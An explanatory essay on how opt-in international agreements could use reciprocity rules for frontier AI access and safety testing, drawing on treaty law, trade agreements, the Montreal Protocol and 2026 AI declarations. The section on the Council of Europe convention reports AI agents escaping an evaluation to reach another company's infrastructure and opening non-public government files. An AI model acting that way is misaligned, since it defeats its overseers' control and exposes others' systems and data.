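# Opt-in International Agreements with Reciprocity Rules for Frontier AI Development and Access

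## What an opt-in agreement with reciprocity rules is

An opt-in international agreement binds only the states that choose to join it. A reciprocity rule makes what one member owes or receives depend on what another member does. Under an opt-in agreement with reciprocity rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them), states that accept certain duties over AI receive certain benefits from the other members, and states that decline the duties do not.

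In a hypothetical agreement, state A is home to a company that builds leading models, while state B has only smaller developers. A gives B access to a model only while B applies the same pre-release tests as A. These tests might check whether a model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. B wants access to the model, and A wants B's developers to meet its testing standard so that they don't release a dangerous one.

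Drafters of an opt-in agreement settle the terms among willing states and let others join later. Drafters of a universal treaty, by contrast, want every state to join and often negotiate by consensus, which lets one unwilling government hold up the text. Both kinds of agreement bind only the states that accept them, so consent alone does not distinguish them. Lawyers call an agreement among a subset of states "plurilateral", whether it is made inside or outside a wider organisation.

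Scholars disagree on whether such an agreement counts as multilateral. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from John Ruggie's definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that set the proper conduct for a class of actions. An opt-in agreement can meet this definition. But Natorski also cites Vincent Pouliot, who treats multilateral practice as inclusive and non-discriminatory and distinguishes it from coalitions of the willing. An agreement that keeps benefits from outsiders is hard to reconcile with Pouliot's view.

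If states A and B write terms only for each other, they have a bilateral deal, and a third state, C, would have to bargain from scratch. The deal becomes an opt-in agreement once C can accept the same terms and get the same access. A declaration is weaker than either. The 2023 AI Safety Summit declaration warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI, but a government that signed such a text and then did nothing would lose no benefits under it.

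### What "access" can mean

Access to AI covers several different things, and they differ most in how easily the giver can take them back.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, and analysts usually measure it in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip with half the peak speed counts as half an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is, but ChinaTalk uses it for lack of a better measure.

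Training produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training has a large up-front cost, which the post puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for today's leading models, and that cost stays the same however many people use the model. Inference costs rise with the number of users.

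Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights to themselves and sell hosted access instead, which means that users send requests over the internet and the developer's machines run the model and return the answers. Pre-release access means the use of a model before the public has it, often so that testers or a government can look for dangers and prepare for them. Compute can also be used remotely. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that AI chips, unlike missiles, don't have to be where the user is.

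Suppose A wants its benefit back. It can close a hosted account or end a rental of computing power within a day. Chips that A has already shipped keep working, so A can stop only future deliveries. Weights are even harder to take back, because B can copy them and A has no dependable way to recall the copies. A can therefore largely enforce the "only while" condition in the bargain for hosted access, but can barely enforce it for weights.

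### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The usual vocabulary for such bargains comes from the political scientist Robert Keohane. In *Reciprocity in International Relations*, Keohane (1986) explained that world politics has no common government, so states that cooperate cannot rely on a higher authority or central enforcement. Whatever brings them to cooperate has to be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity meets this condition because each state can enforce the bargain by changing its own conduct.

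Keohane distinguished two forms of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, each state's duty or benefit depends on a defined equivalent from the other. *How to understand international society differently* (Ramel, 2018) adds that the partners identify things of equal value and exchange them within a limited period. Under diffuse reciprocity, states expect a rough balance over time and don't keep an item-by-item account. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau. In Blau's economic exchange, the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, while in his social exchange, they trade a series of somewhat indefinite favours within a general pattern of obligation. Keohane noted that cooperation under diffuse reciprocity depends on whether the group continues to function successfully, not on how particular members behave.

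The bargain between A and B is specific because A gives access to a particular model in exchange for particular tests. In a diffuse version, A would open its models to a group of friendly states, B would share research and incident reports when it had some, and nobody would keep a tally. That version needs far less drafting, but B can do slightly less every year without ever breaking the agreement. The specific version sets out what B owes, but the parties may disagree about how much that should be, such as how many months of testing equal a year of access to a model. A state that decides this for itself will probably favour its own interests.

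*Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) objects that scholars recognise only these two patterns and treat them as opposites, which needlessly limits the understanding of reciprocity. The objection seems fair for AI, because A and B could tie access strictly to testing and still swap incident reports on looser terms.

Why would an exact exchange hold at all without a court or a police force? Keohane's article draws on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model of two players who each gain by cheating. Write C for keeping the bargain and D for breaking it, with A's move first. A then ranks the outcomes

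DC > CC > DD > CD.

State A most prefers that B run the tests while A withholds access to its model. Its second choice is that both keep the bargain, its third is that neither does, and its last is that A grants access while B skips the tests. B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed. In a single round, each state does better by breaking the bargain whatever the other does, so both defect (DD) even though both would prefer mutual cooperation (CC). Repetition changes this because A can respond to skipped tests one month by closing access the next.

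If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Keohane cites work by Kreps and Wilson which found that this result depends on perfect information. Even a little uncertainty, where the players know different things, can make reciprocity rational again. Hosted access gives A and B a long run of rounds with no fixed end. A transfer of weights comes close to a last round, since afterwards A has little left to withhold except the next model.

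### Who benefits, how much each side owes, and what follows a breach

A reciprocity rule can govern three separate matters, and loose talk of "reciprocity" tends to run them together.

Reciprocity rules determine, among other things, who receives a benefit. State A shares its model only with states that apply the tests. State C never joined, so it gets no access, though it has done nothing wrong.

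A reciprocity rule can also set how much one state owes another. Suppose A tests for cyber and biological risks, and B agrees to test only for cyber risks. A then owes B a narrower benefit, perhaps a version of the model that refuses advanced biology questions. Neither state has broken a promise; A owes less because B promised less, and B can widen A's duty by agreeing to test for biological risks too.

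Suppose B promised both sets of tests but then let a developer skip one, and A suspends access until B resumes testing. Someone has to decide whether B breached the agreement, how much access A may withdraw in response, and when A must restore it.

The example's phrase "only while" leaves unclear whether testing is a condition of eligibility or a duty that B can breach. If it is a condition, B loses access as soon as the tests stop, and A doesn't have to accuse B of a breach. This is quick, but it also gives A an easy pretext for cutting B off. If testing is a duty, A must establish a breach before ending access, so B gets a hearing and can keep using the model in the meantime, even if the tests have stopped. Treaty drafters use separate clauses for eligibility and breach.

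Reciprocity in kind fits safety duties poorly. If B stops testing, A could drop its own tests, much as a state answers a tariff with a tariff, but A's tests protect its own population and everyone else the model could affect. Keohane raised a related difficulty about hostages. Many ethical doctrines would forbid a state to seize innocent people because its adversary had done so, and reciprocity may be impossible where two sides hold very different standards. For AI, the natural response to a breach is to withdraw a benefit while keeping the safety duty in force, which requires a benefit the other side would miss.

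### How unevenly states hold compute

Computing power is the easiest part of AI capability to count, and the United States has most of it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives matching figures for the United States and China, but as shares of the total performance in its own dataset rather than of the world's.

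A newer count from October 2026, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI, is based on customs records. It puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Both shares are lower than the 2025 figures, but the methods differ too much to infer a decline, as Epoch AI adds up where chips have gone since 2022. More recent data suggests the American share is rising. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives it as 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The same report puts China at roughly 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because it depends more on weaker chips.

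Everyone else has a small share. The Indian news site ABP Live (2026) puts India's share at 1.6%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

Compute can also be counted by owner or user rather than by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users reach remotely in other countries. That would be about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Rented chips abroad may explain part of the gap between this share and Epoch AI's 10%, though the two totals come from different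 methods and ChinaTalk says its own is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

None of these counts shows what a government can promise. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, traced positions in the AI supply chain both to the state where a firm has its headquarters and to the state where the work takes place. They recorded nine positions for companies headquartered in Switzerland and one for operations located there. For Vietnam, they recorded one position by headquarters and four by location. They caution that neither link alone establishes government control. State A can offer its company's model to State B only if A's law or influence reaches the company.

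The imbalance gives states without their own compute a reason to accept obligations in return for access. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems exposes itself to data theft, poor terms of trade and the selective withholding of the best capabilities, while one that holds back may fall behind economically and militarily. According to the post on the OECD's site, suppliers can restrict or withdraw access at any time. In 2026, the United States restricted access and later restored it. With a reciprocity rule, B would at least know in advance what it must do to keep the model and on what grounds A may take it away.

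### Arguments for and against opting in

The simplest argument for opt-in rules is speed. Stanford HAI reports that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held through a three-year negotiation, the world would have about 36 times as much compute at the end as at the start, and any numerical threshold the delegates had written would be out of date. A few willing states can presumably agree on a text, and later revise it, faster than nearly two hundred can.

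States in an opt-in agreement can also agree on more, because a text that every government must accept tends to ask only for what the least willing government will accept. Natorski's account of AI diplomacy loosely fits this pattern. It describes hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles but no comprehensive global framework, and only a few states take part continuously in the most significant efforts. If states A and B want shared tests with inspectors and deadlines, a state that dislikes inspectors can stay out of the agreement but can't veto it.

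The states that matter most may choose not to join. On Epoch AI's figures, an agreement without the United States would leave out 72% of the compute acquired since 2022, and one without both the United States and China would cover only about 18%, or 10% on the blueprint's figures. Other states can still try a different kind of opt-in agreement, in which members create the benefit before they share it. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool computing power and talent and develop their own frontier models, and GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, made a similar call to India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states in September 2026.

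How much a nonmember's absence harms the members depends on the agreement's purpose. Access is a club benefit, which members can share with each other and withhold from outsiders, and it keeps its value for A and B whether or not C joins. Protection from dangerous models does depend on C. If C's developers build such a model without testing it, A and B share the risk with everyone else, and testing their own models does not reduce that risk.

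The other objection is that even if powerful states join, some states would be left out because they lack the means to take part. A government with no testing institute and few engineers cannot apply A's tests, even if it wants to. A rule that treats it like a state that refused will widen the gap that Abecassis and colleagues describe. A could lend testers or accept results from another member's laboratory. Either would bring more states in, but would loosen the match between what each side gives and what it gets.

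## How treaties write reciprocity into their clauses

Drafters of an AI agreement could borrow from the reciprocity rules that governments have used for decades to settle who can sue whom, who can bid for public contracts, who can trade in ozone-damaging chemicals and what a state may do when a partner breaks a treaty. These rules work quite differently, and a clause that suits one AI duty can be useless for another.

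### Matching acceptance

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both consent. Under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, a state can consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction "in relation to any other state accepting the same obligation" (quoted in Tomuschat 2019). Article 36(3) allows a state to make its declaration unconditionally, on condition of reciprocity, or for a limited time. Many states also attach reservations that exclude certain kinds of dispute.

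In *Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice had to decide what happens when only one of the two states has made a reservation. France sued Norway on behalf of French holders of old Norwegian bonds, which France believed Norway had to repay in gold. France's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway had made no such exclusion, but it relied on France's, arguing that the bonds were a matter for Norwegian law and courts.

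Norway won when the judges found, by twelve votes to three, that they could not hear France's lawsuit, according to the International Court of Justice's summary. The Court reasoned that two separate declarations give it jurisdiction only as far as they coincide, and France's was narrower because of a reservation France had written to protect itself from being sued.

An AI agreement could make inspections reciprocal. Each member would declare which of its developers' safety tests it will open to foreign inspectors, and would owe that access only to members that open the same tests. Suppose state A opens its tests for cyberattack risk, biological-weapon risk and loss of control (a model acting outside its operators' authority). State B opens the first two, and state C opens the first and third. A and B would owe each other access to the cyberattack and biological-weapon tests, A and C to the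 cyberattack and loss-of-control tests, and B and C to the cyberattack tests only.

| Pair | First state opens | Second state opens | What they owe each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cyber, biological, loss of control | Cyber, biological | Cyber, biological |
| A and C | Cyber, biological, loss of control | Cyber, loss of control | Cyber, loss of control |
| B and C | Cyber, biological | Cyber, loss of control | Cyber |

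A's broad declaration doesn't expose it to one-sided inspection, because A owes B only what B has accepted and owes C only what C has accepted. B and C owe each other less than either offered. If B later adds loss of control to its list, its bargains with A and C both widen without renegotiation. This saves a lot of negotiation in a larger group, since twenty members form 190 pairs but need only twenty declarations.

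A state can agree to answer one country's lawsuits and refuse another's, so the Court's cases don't show the limit of matching acceptance. Similarly, state A can show its test results to state B and withhold them from state C. But A can't run the tests for B's benefit alone, because a safer model is safer for everyone it reaches. Matching acceptance therefore suits what one state gives another, such as inspection rights, data and access to models, but offers little guidance on how carefully a state should treat its own developers.

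A national security exclusion would be the obvious AI counterpart to France's reservation. If B excludes from inspection any laboratory that B itself considers essential to its security, then under the reasoning in *Norwegian Loans*, A could close its own laboratories to B on the same ground. This risk should discourage B from drafting the exclusion too broadly, but only if B wants to inspect A. A state that cares more about keeping inspectors out than about sending its own would readily accept the trade.

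The International Court of Justice did not decide whether a state may judge for itself if a dispute falls outside the Court's jurisdiction. Article 36(6) of the Court's Statute gives the Court the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction, which is hard to reconcile with a reservation that lets France decide. But neither party had challenged the reservation's validity, so the Court applied it as it stood. Drafters of AI agreements could avoid the problem by letting a panel rule on security exclusions or by listing the excluded sites in advance.

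A similar rule applies to treaty reservations in general. Under Article 21 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty on how treaties work, a valid reservation changes the reserving state's duties towards a party that accepts it and, to the same extent, that party's duties towards the reserving state. The other parties' duties to each other stay the same. Drafters who don't want duties to vary between parties in this way can prohibit reservations.

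#### What a state cannot match down

The United States tried to broaden the matching rule in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1984). Its 1946 declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction required six months' notice before termination. On 6 April 1984 the US government announced that, with immediate effect, the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued three days later.

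The American lawyers relied on reciprocity. They argued that Nicaragua could end its declaration at once because the declaration had no fixed duration. Nicaragua had therefore not accepted "the same obligation" to give notice, they said, and could not hold the United States to it.

The International Court of Justice (1984) disagreed, holding that reciprocity applies to the scope and substance of commitments, including reservations, but not to the formal conditions of their creation, duration or end. A state can rely on a limit in the other side's declaration, but cannot use reciprocity to escape the terms of its own declaration. The judges also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn immediately. By analogy with treaty law, they thought good faith required reasonable notice and that three days was too short.

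For AI, this matters most to a state that depends on someone else's model. Suppose state A promises state B six months' notice before ending its hosted access, while B makes no promise about how long it will allow inspections. On the Court's reasoning, B can still demand the six months' notice, and A has to negotiate equal notice periods if it wants them.

Timing is another difficulty, because the International Court of Justice compares two states' declarations only when one of them files its case. A state could therefore accept jurisdiction shortly before suing. Australia's declaration guards against this by excluding disputes with a state that accepted jurisdiction only for that dispute, or less than twelve months before filing (*Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof*, in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database). An AI agreement might need a similar waiting period to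 stop a government from opening its tests a week before a major model comes out, collecting access and closing them again.

States still use and revise these declarations. In July 2024 Poland replaced its 1996 declaration with a new one that took effect six months later. In the text in Verdragenbank, Poland accepts jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity and excludes, among other things, disputes from before 25 September 1990. Under the reasoning in *Norwegian Loans*, a state that Poland sues could also rely on that exclusion.

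### Benefits for members only

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an opt-in agreement on government purchasing. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2019) gives the text as the parties revised it in 2012. Each party must "immediately and unconditionally" treat the goods, services and suppliers of every other party no less favourably than its own. Companies from WTO members that have not joined the agreement have no such right.

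The promise covers only what each party lists in its annexes. There, each party names the central ministries, regional bodies and other public entities it will open to foreign bidders, the goods, services and construction work it will include, and the value above which a contract is covered. Parties can therefore bargain over the lists before a newcomer joins, and don't need to compare individual contracts afterwards.

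The lists can also distinguish between members. For one group of central government authorities, *EU Terms of New Zealand's Accession to the Revised GPA* names the parties whose suppliers the EU will admit: the United States, Canada, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Armenia, Taiwan and, once it joined, New Zealand. Suppliers from a party missing from that list had no claim to bid under that entry, even though the party belonged to the same agreement. The annexes therefore reintroduce specific reciprocity, country by country, into an agreement whose text provides for equal treatment.

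The reciprocal terms also have to bind the officials who make purchases. A British regulation, *Conditions relating to the GPA and other international agreements*, required contracting authorities to give foreign signatories' suppliers equal treatment only "in so far as" certain EU annexes covered them. An AI agreement would need similar national laws, but they would have to cover private companies too, because those companies run most of the models that members would want to share.

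An AI clause on this pattern might read: "Each member shall give users in other members access to the models and computing services in its schedule, on terms no less favourable than it gives its own users." Member A could list its hosted models in its schedule but leave out their weights. It could also give all members access to its general model and open a cyber-defence model only to member B, in return for B's incident data.

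Copying the procurement agreement would also mean copying its security exception. This lets a party take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in buying arms, or in procurement indispensable for national security or defence. Like France's reservation, the wording leaves much of the judgement to the state that wants to avoid its obligations. The exception does limited harm in procurement because governments buy many things with no military use. But a single frontier model may both write office software and find vulnerabilities in a foreign network, so an AI exception with the same wording could cover most of what parties offer in their schedules.

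The rules for valuing contracts transfer better to AI. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text forbids a public body to split a purchase so that each part falls below the threshold. For a rental with no fixed end, the body has to multiply the monthly payment by 48, so a service costing $100,000 a month counts as a $4.8 million contract. If an AI duty began at a set amount of training compute, drafters would want similar counting rules, since a developer could otherwise train one model in several stages and report each as a separate, smaller run.

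The agreement also provides for a government that wants to meet its duties but can't yet, such as one with no testing institute. Each party is to give a developing country that joins the best coverage it gives anyone, subject to terms negotiated to keep a balance. With the parties' consent, the developing country can also delay most of its duties, though not its duty to treat the other parties alike. The delay is five years for the least developed countries and up to three years for other developing countries.

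B could likewise receive hosted access on the day it joins and have three years to set up its tests. This is generous, but it weakens the "only while" condition for three years, which is a very long time given how fast AI compute is growing. A shorter delay, with A lending testers to B, would probably be safer.

#### When members let outsiders share

The WTO's 1996 Information Technology Agreement also binds only those that join, but it treats outsiders in nearly the opposite way. Participants agreed to abolish their tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors from every WTO member, including those that had not joined. To limit how much outsiders could benefit without cutting their own tariffs, they made the deal conditional on participation by states that together accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products.

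Here, participants must cut tariffs only once the group reaches a threshold size. They then owe the cuts to all, including states that give nothing in return, so reciprocity holds only among the participants.

This approach could suit AI benefits that cost little to share or that work better when more states have them. For example, members might agree to accept safety test reports in one common format from developers in any country, once enough of the industry's home states had signed. The approach would be a poor fit for access to a dangerous cyber model, because outsiders would get the capability without the safeguards.

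The threshold would also be hard to meet if drafters measured it in compute. The United States holds so much of the world's AI compute that no group could reach 90% without it. A group without China could reach 90% only if nearly every other state joined. Drafters could measure something else, such as the number of leading developers, but one or two governments would probably still hold a veto.

### Restrictions on outsiders

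Both WTO agreements give members benefits. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, goes further and requires parties to stop trading those chemicals with non-parties. The original *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gave each party one year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, it also barred certain developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. UNEP's current *Article 4* extends the export ban to every party.

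The restrictions extend beyond the chemicals to products that contain them. Parties were to list these products and then ban imports of them from non-parties. They also had to consider whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. This last step would be especially hard with AI. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned coolant, but has little chance of telling whether a company used a non-member's untested model to write its accounting software.

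The restrictions apply to non-parties, and paragraph 9 counts a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, even if it has joined the protocol for others. Governments added chemicals through amendments, and some members were slow to ratify them. A member could therefore trade freely in one substance and face a ban on another. An AI agreement could treat capabilities the same way, with a state counted as a member for cyber risks and a non-party for biological ones.

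Paragraph 8, the most interesting part for AI, lets parties trade with a state that follows the controls but never accepted them. A meeting of the parties must determine that the state fully complies, and the state must submit data to show it. The 1987 version allowed only imports from such a state, while the current one also allows exports to it.

Governments have used this exception repeatedly. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision on Colombia and later decisions on Belgium, Poland and Portugal, on Tajikistan, and on a group that includes Kenya, Bolivia and Haiti. The later decisions all concern the protocol's Beijing Amendment.

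In an AI agreement, such an exception would help state C, which has not joined. A clause might read: "No member shall permit the export of advanced AI chips to a non-member, unless the members determine, from data that state has supplied, that it applies the required tests in full." C's parliament might refuse to ratify for reasons unrelated to safety, and A would still have its reason to sell.

The exception does not weaken the pressure to join very much, because C has to carry the same burden as a member and gets no vote on the rules. Proving compliance is a bigger problem. A country can report how many tonnes of a chemical it makes and imports. But to show that its developers test every frontier model, C would have to reveal the models it knows about and persuade the members that there are no others, and it may never have accepted inspection.

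UNEP's text also makes an exception to the parties' duties to discourage technology exports to non-parties and withhold subsidies for them. These duties do not cover equipment and technology that help contain, recycle or destroy the chemicals, or develop substitutes. An AI agreement could make a similar exception for security fixes and testing software, because members would gain little by making an outsider's models less safe. But testing software can also show a developer how to make a model more capable, so members would have to check which tools qualify.

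Whether such restrictions persuade a state to join depends on what it can buy elsewhere or build itself.

### Suspension after a breach

Poland and Norway relied on a limit and C stayed out, so none of them broke a promise. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies only when a state seriously violates a duty it has accepted. Trans-Lex's online copy of the Convention, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), defines a "material breach" as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Sending A a test report two days late is unlikely to qualify, but if B hides an untested frontier model, that probably does.

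If A and B are the only parties, A may then invoke the breach as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it, in whole or in part. With more parties, the response depends on whom the breach affects:

- The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
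- Any other party can suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since one state's secret rearmament can undo the reason for everyone else's restraint.

A state normally can't do this immediately. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention requires it to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. In that time, B could copy much of what it has access to. But Article 60(4) lets treaties set their own rules on breach, so an AI agreement could allow a short emergency suspension with a hearing afterwards. Establishing a breach and choosing a proportionate response are problems of verification and enforcement.

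### Are AI safety duties concessions or protections?

Under Article 60(5), a state may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, in particular bans on reprisals against the people those treaties protect. If B mistreats its prisoners of war, A may not respond by mistreating prisoners from B. The prisoners did not commit the breach and cannot end it. A owes them decent treatment because they are people in its power, regardless of how B behaves. Keohane's example of the hostages relies on the same reasoning.

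In a trade concession, by contrast, country A lowers its tariff on country B's steel because B lowers its tariff on A's wheat. If B raises its tariff again, A can do the same, which is a natural response because each cut was made in return for the other. The loss falls mostly on B's steelmakers, who can lobby their government to back down. A's steel buyers also pay more, but they had no treaty right to cheap steel.

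Access to a model fits the concession pattern. Pre-release testing is closer to a protection, because if one party dropped its tests in response to another's breach, most of the people it endangered would have had no part in that breach.

There is a serious objection to treating every safety duty this way. Testing takes time. If B's developers skip it and release their models months earlier, A's developers lose customers each time they comply, and A's government may also fear losing a military lead. A promise to keep testing whatever B does would then resemble unilateral disarmament more than humane treatment of prisoners. B might even cheat because it knows A can't respond in kind.

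The objection is stronger the more good A's duty still does after B has broken the same one. A's biological tests still prevent A's own model from helping a poisoner, whatever B's model does. A limit on the size of training runs might lose much of its purpose if B ignores it, although A would still avoid whatever risks its own larger model would create. Such a limit is closer to disarmament, and it would be easier to defend letting every member suspend it after a grave breach. Agreements to limit development therefore need different breach rules from agreements to test.

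The worry about competition also doesn't show that A should drop its tests while it can still withhold access or chips. If B has its own models and chips, A has little leverage, but dropping the tests would help A commercially while harming the public.

A probably could not safely rely on Article 60(5) itself to keep the testing duties in place. Typical humanitarian treaties protect identifiable people, such as prisoners and wounded soldiers, or people's basic rights. An AI agreement would mix public safety with trade and national security, so a government that wanted to suspend its tests could argue that the treaty as a whole has no humanitarian character. Its opponents could answer that tests against biological weapons directly protect human life, but neither side would have a clear precedent.

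Drafters can avoid this dispute by stating in the agreement which duties survive a breach, as Article 60(4) allows. A clause could read: "A member may suspend another member's access after a material breach. No breach releases a member from its duty to test its own models before release." Incident reports would need more careful wording. A warning that a model is helping criminals attack hospitals protects patients in B, so A should send it even while B is in breach. The technical details of the flaw might help B's own hackers, so A would have good reason to withhold them until B resumed its tests.

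## What governments have signed on frontier AI

By December 2026, governments had opened for signature a treaty on AI and two voluntary calls on frontier models. The United States and China had reached understandings of their own, and Singapore, China and the UN Secretary-General had each proposed something larger. As governments have described them, none of these texts and plans gives members a benefit that it denies to states that refuse matching duties.

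| Instrument | Who may join | What a member owes | Does the duty depend on others' conduct? | What outsiders lose | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Council members, the EU and states that helped draft it; others by invitation once it is in force | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI affects them | No | Nothing | Yes, for states that ratify, once it is in force |
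| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | National leaders | Political support for testing, incident reports and a possible new body | No | Nothing | No |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security (November 2026) | Governments, companies and civil society groups | Work on common tests, public results, early warnings and liability | No | Perhaps some early warnings | No |
| Singapore's UN framework convention (proposed September 2026) | Presumably all UN members | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Would bind states that ratify |
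| UN framework sought by António Guterres (November 2026) | UN members | Undecided, with independent oversight | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal of July 2025) | Willing countries | Undecided when proposed | Undecided when proposed | Undecided when proposed | Would depend on its charter |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | Talks, and messages about serious incidents | Not expressly | Third states have no way in | Political commitment |
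| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | The United States and China | Human involvement in major military action | Not expressly | Third states have no way in | Political commitment |

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Several non-European states helped draft it and may join. The United States signed on the first day. Canada signed in February 2025 after its government consulted experts, Indigenous groups and the public, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. A state signals support by signing but takes on the convention's duties only when it ratifies.

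Each party must make sure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also address risks from private companies' AI, though it has some choice about how. These duties don't vary with other parties' behaviour. If one party let its police misuse facial recognition, the others would still owe their own residents the same protection. In this respect the convention resembles the humanitarian treaties that Article 60(5) protects from reprisals.

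The convention's exclusions make it a weak instrument for frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to national security work, and it leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. But the AI incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened at that stage. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes several, all during testing, before the systems reached customers. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that do tasks on their own) escaped from an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Australia's health insurance system, although a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data.

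The convention's research exclusion doesn't cover testing that could interfere with human rights. A party could therefore argue that the convention applies to such a test, but a government that disagreed could easily resist the argument.

The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so five countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force. This low threshold does little harm because a government has less reason to wait for others before protecting its own residents from abusive AI than before cutting tariffs under the Information Technology Agreement. A low threshold would do more harm in an agreement to limit the size of training runs.

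### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a statement on frontier models at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 signatories. One is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, and the other 21 are leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

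A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or the count treated Finland's two names as two countries. In late November, Biometric Update still reported 22 signatories, which suggests that not many more had joined.

Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the governments that had not signed. By Epoch AI's count, the signatories' territories combined therefore hold at most 18% of the compute acquired since 2022.

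The leaders call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory, since a company can drop its own rule at any time, but no signatory promises to pass such a law. The leaders also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

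Some press coverage made the call sound stronger than it is. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a demand for binding government oversight. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) follows the text more closely, noting that the call creates no agency, testing regime or specific thresholds.

The signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they want stronger oversight without a wider gap in access to AI's benefits. They attach no conditions to this request, which puts it in tension with reciprocity. An opt-in agreement that withheld testing help from outsiders would give governments a reason to join, but it would also deny help to the countries the signatories want to support. Members could avoid this conflict by offering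 testing help to everyone and reserving access to models for states that use that help.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, partly by video link. The meeting ended with a second voluntary text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

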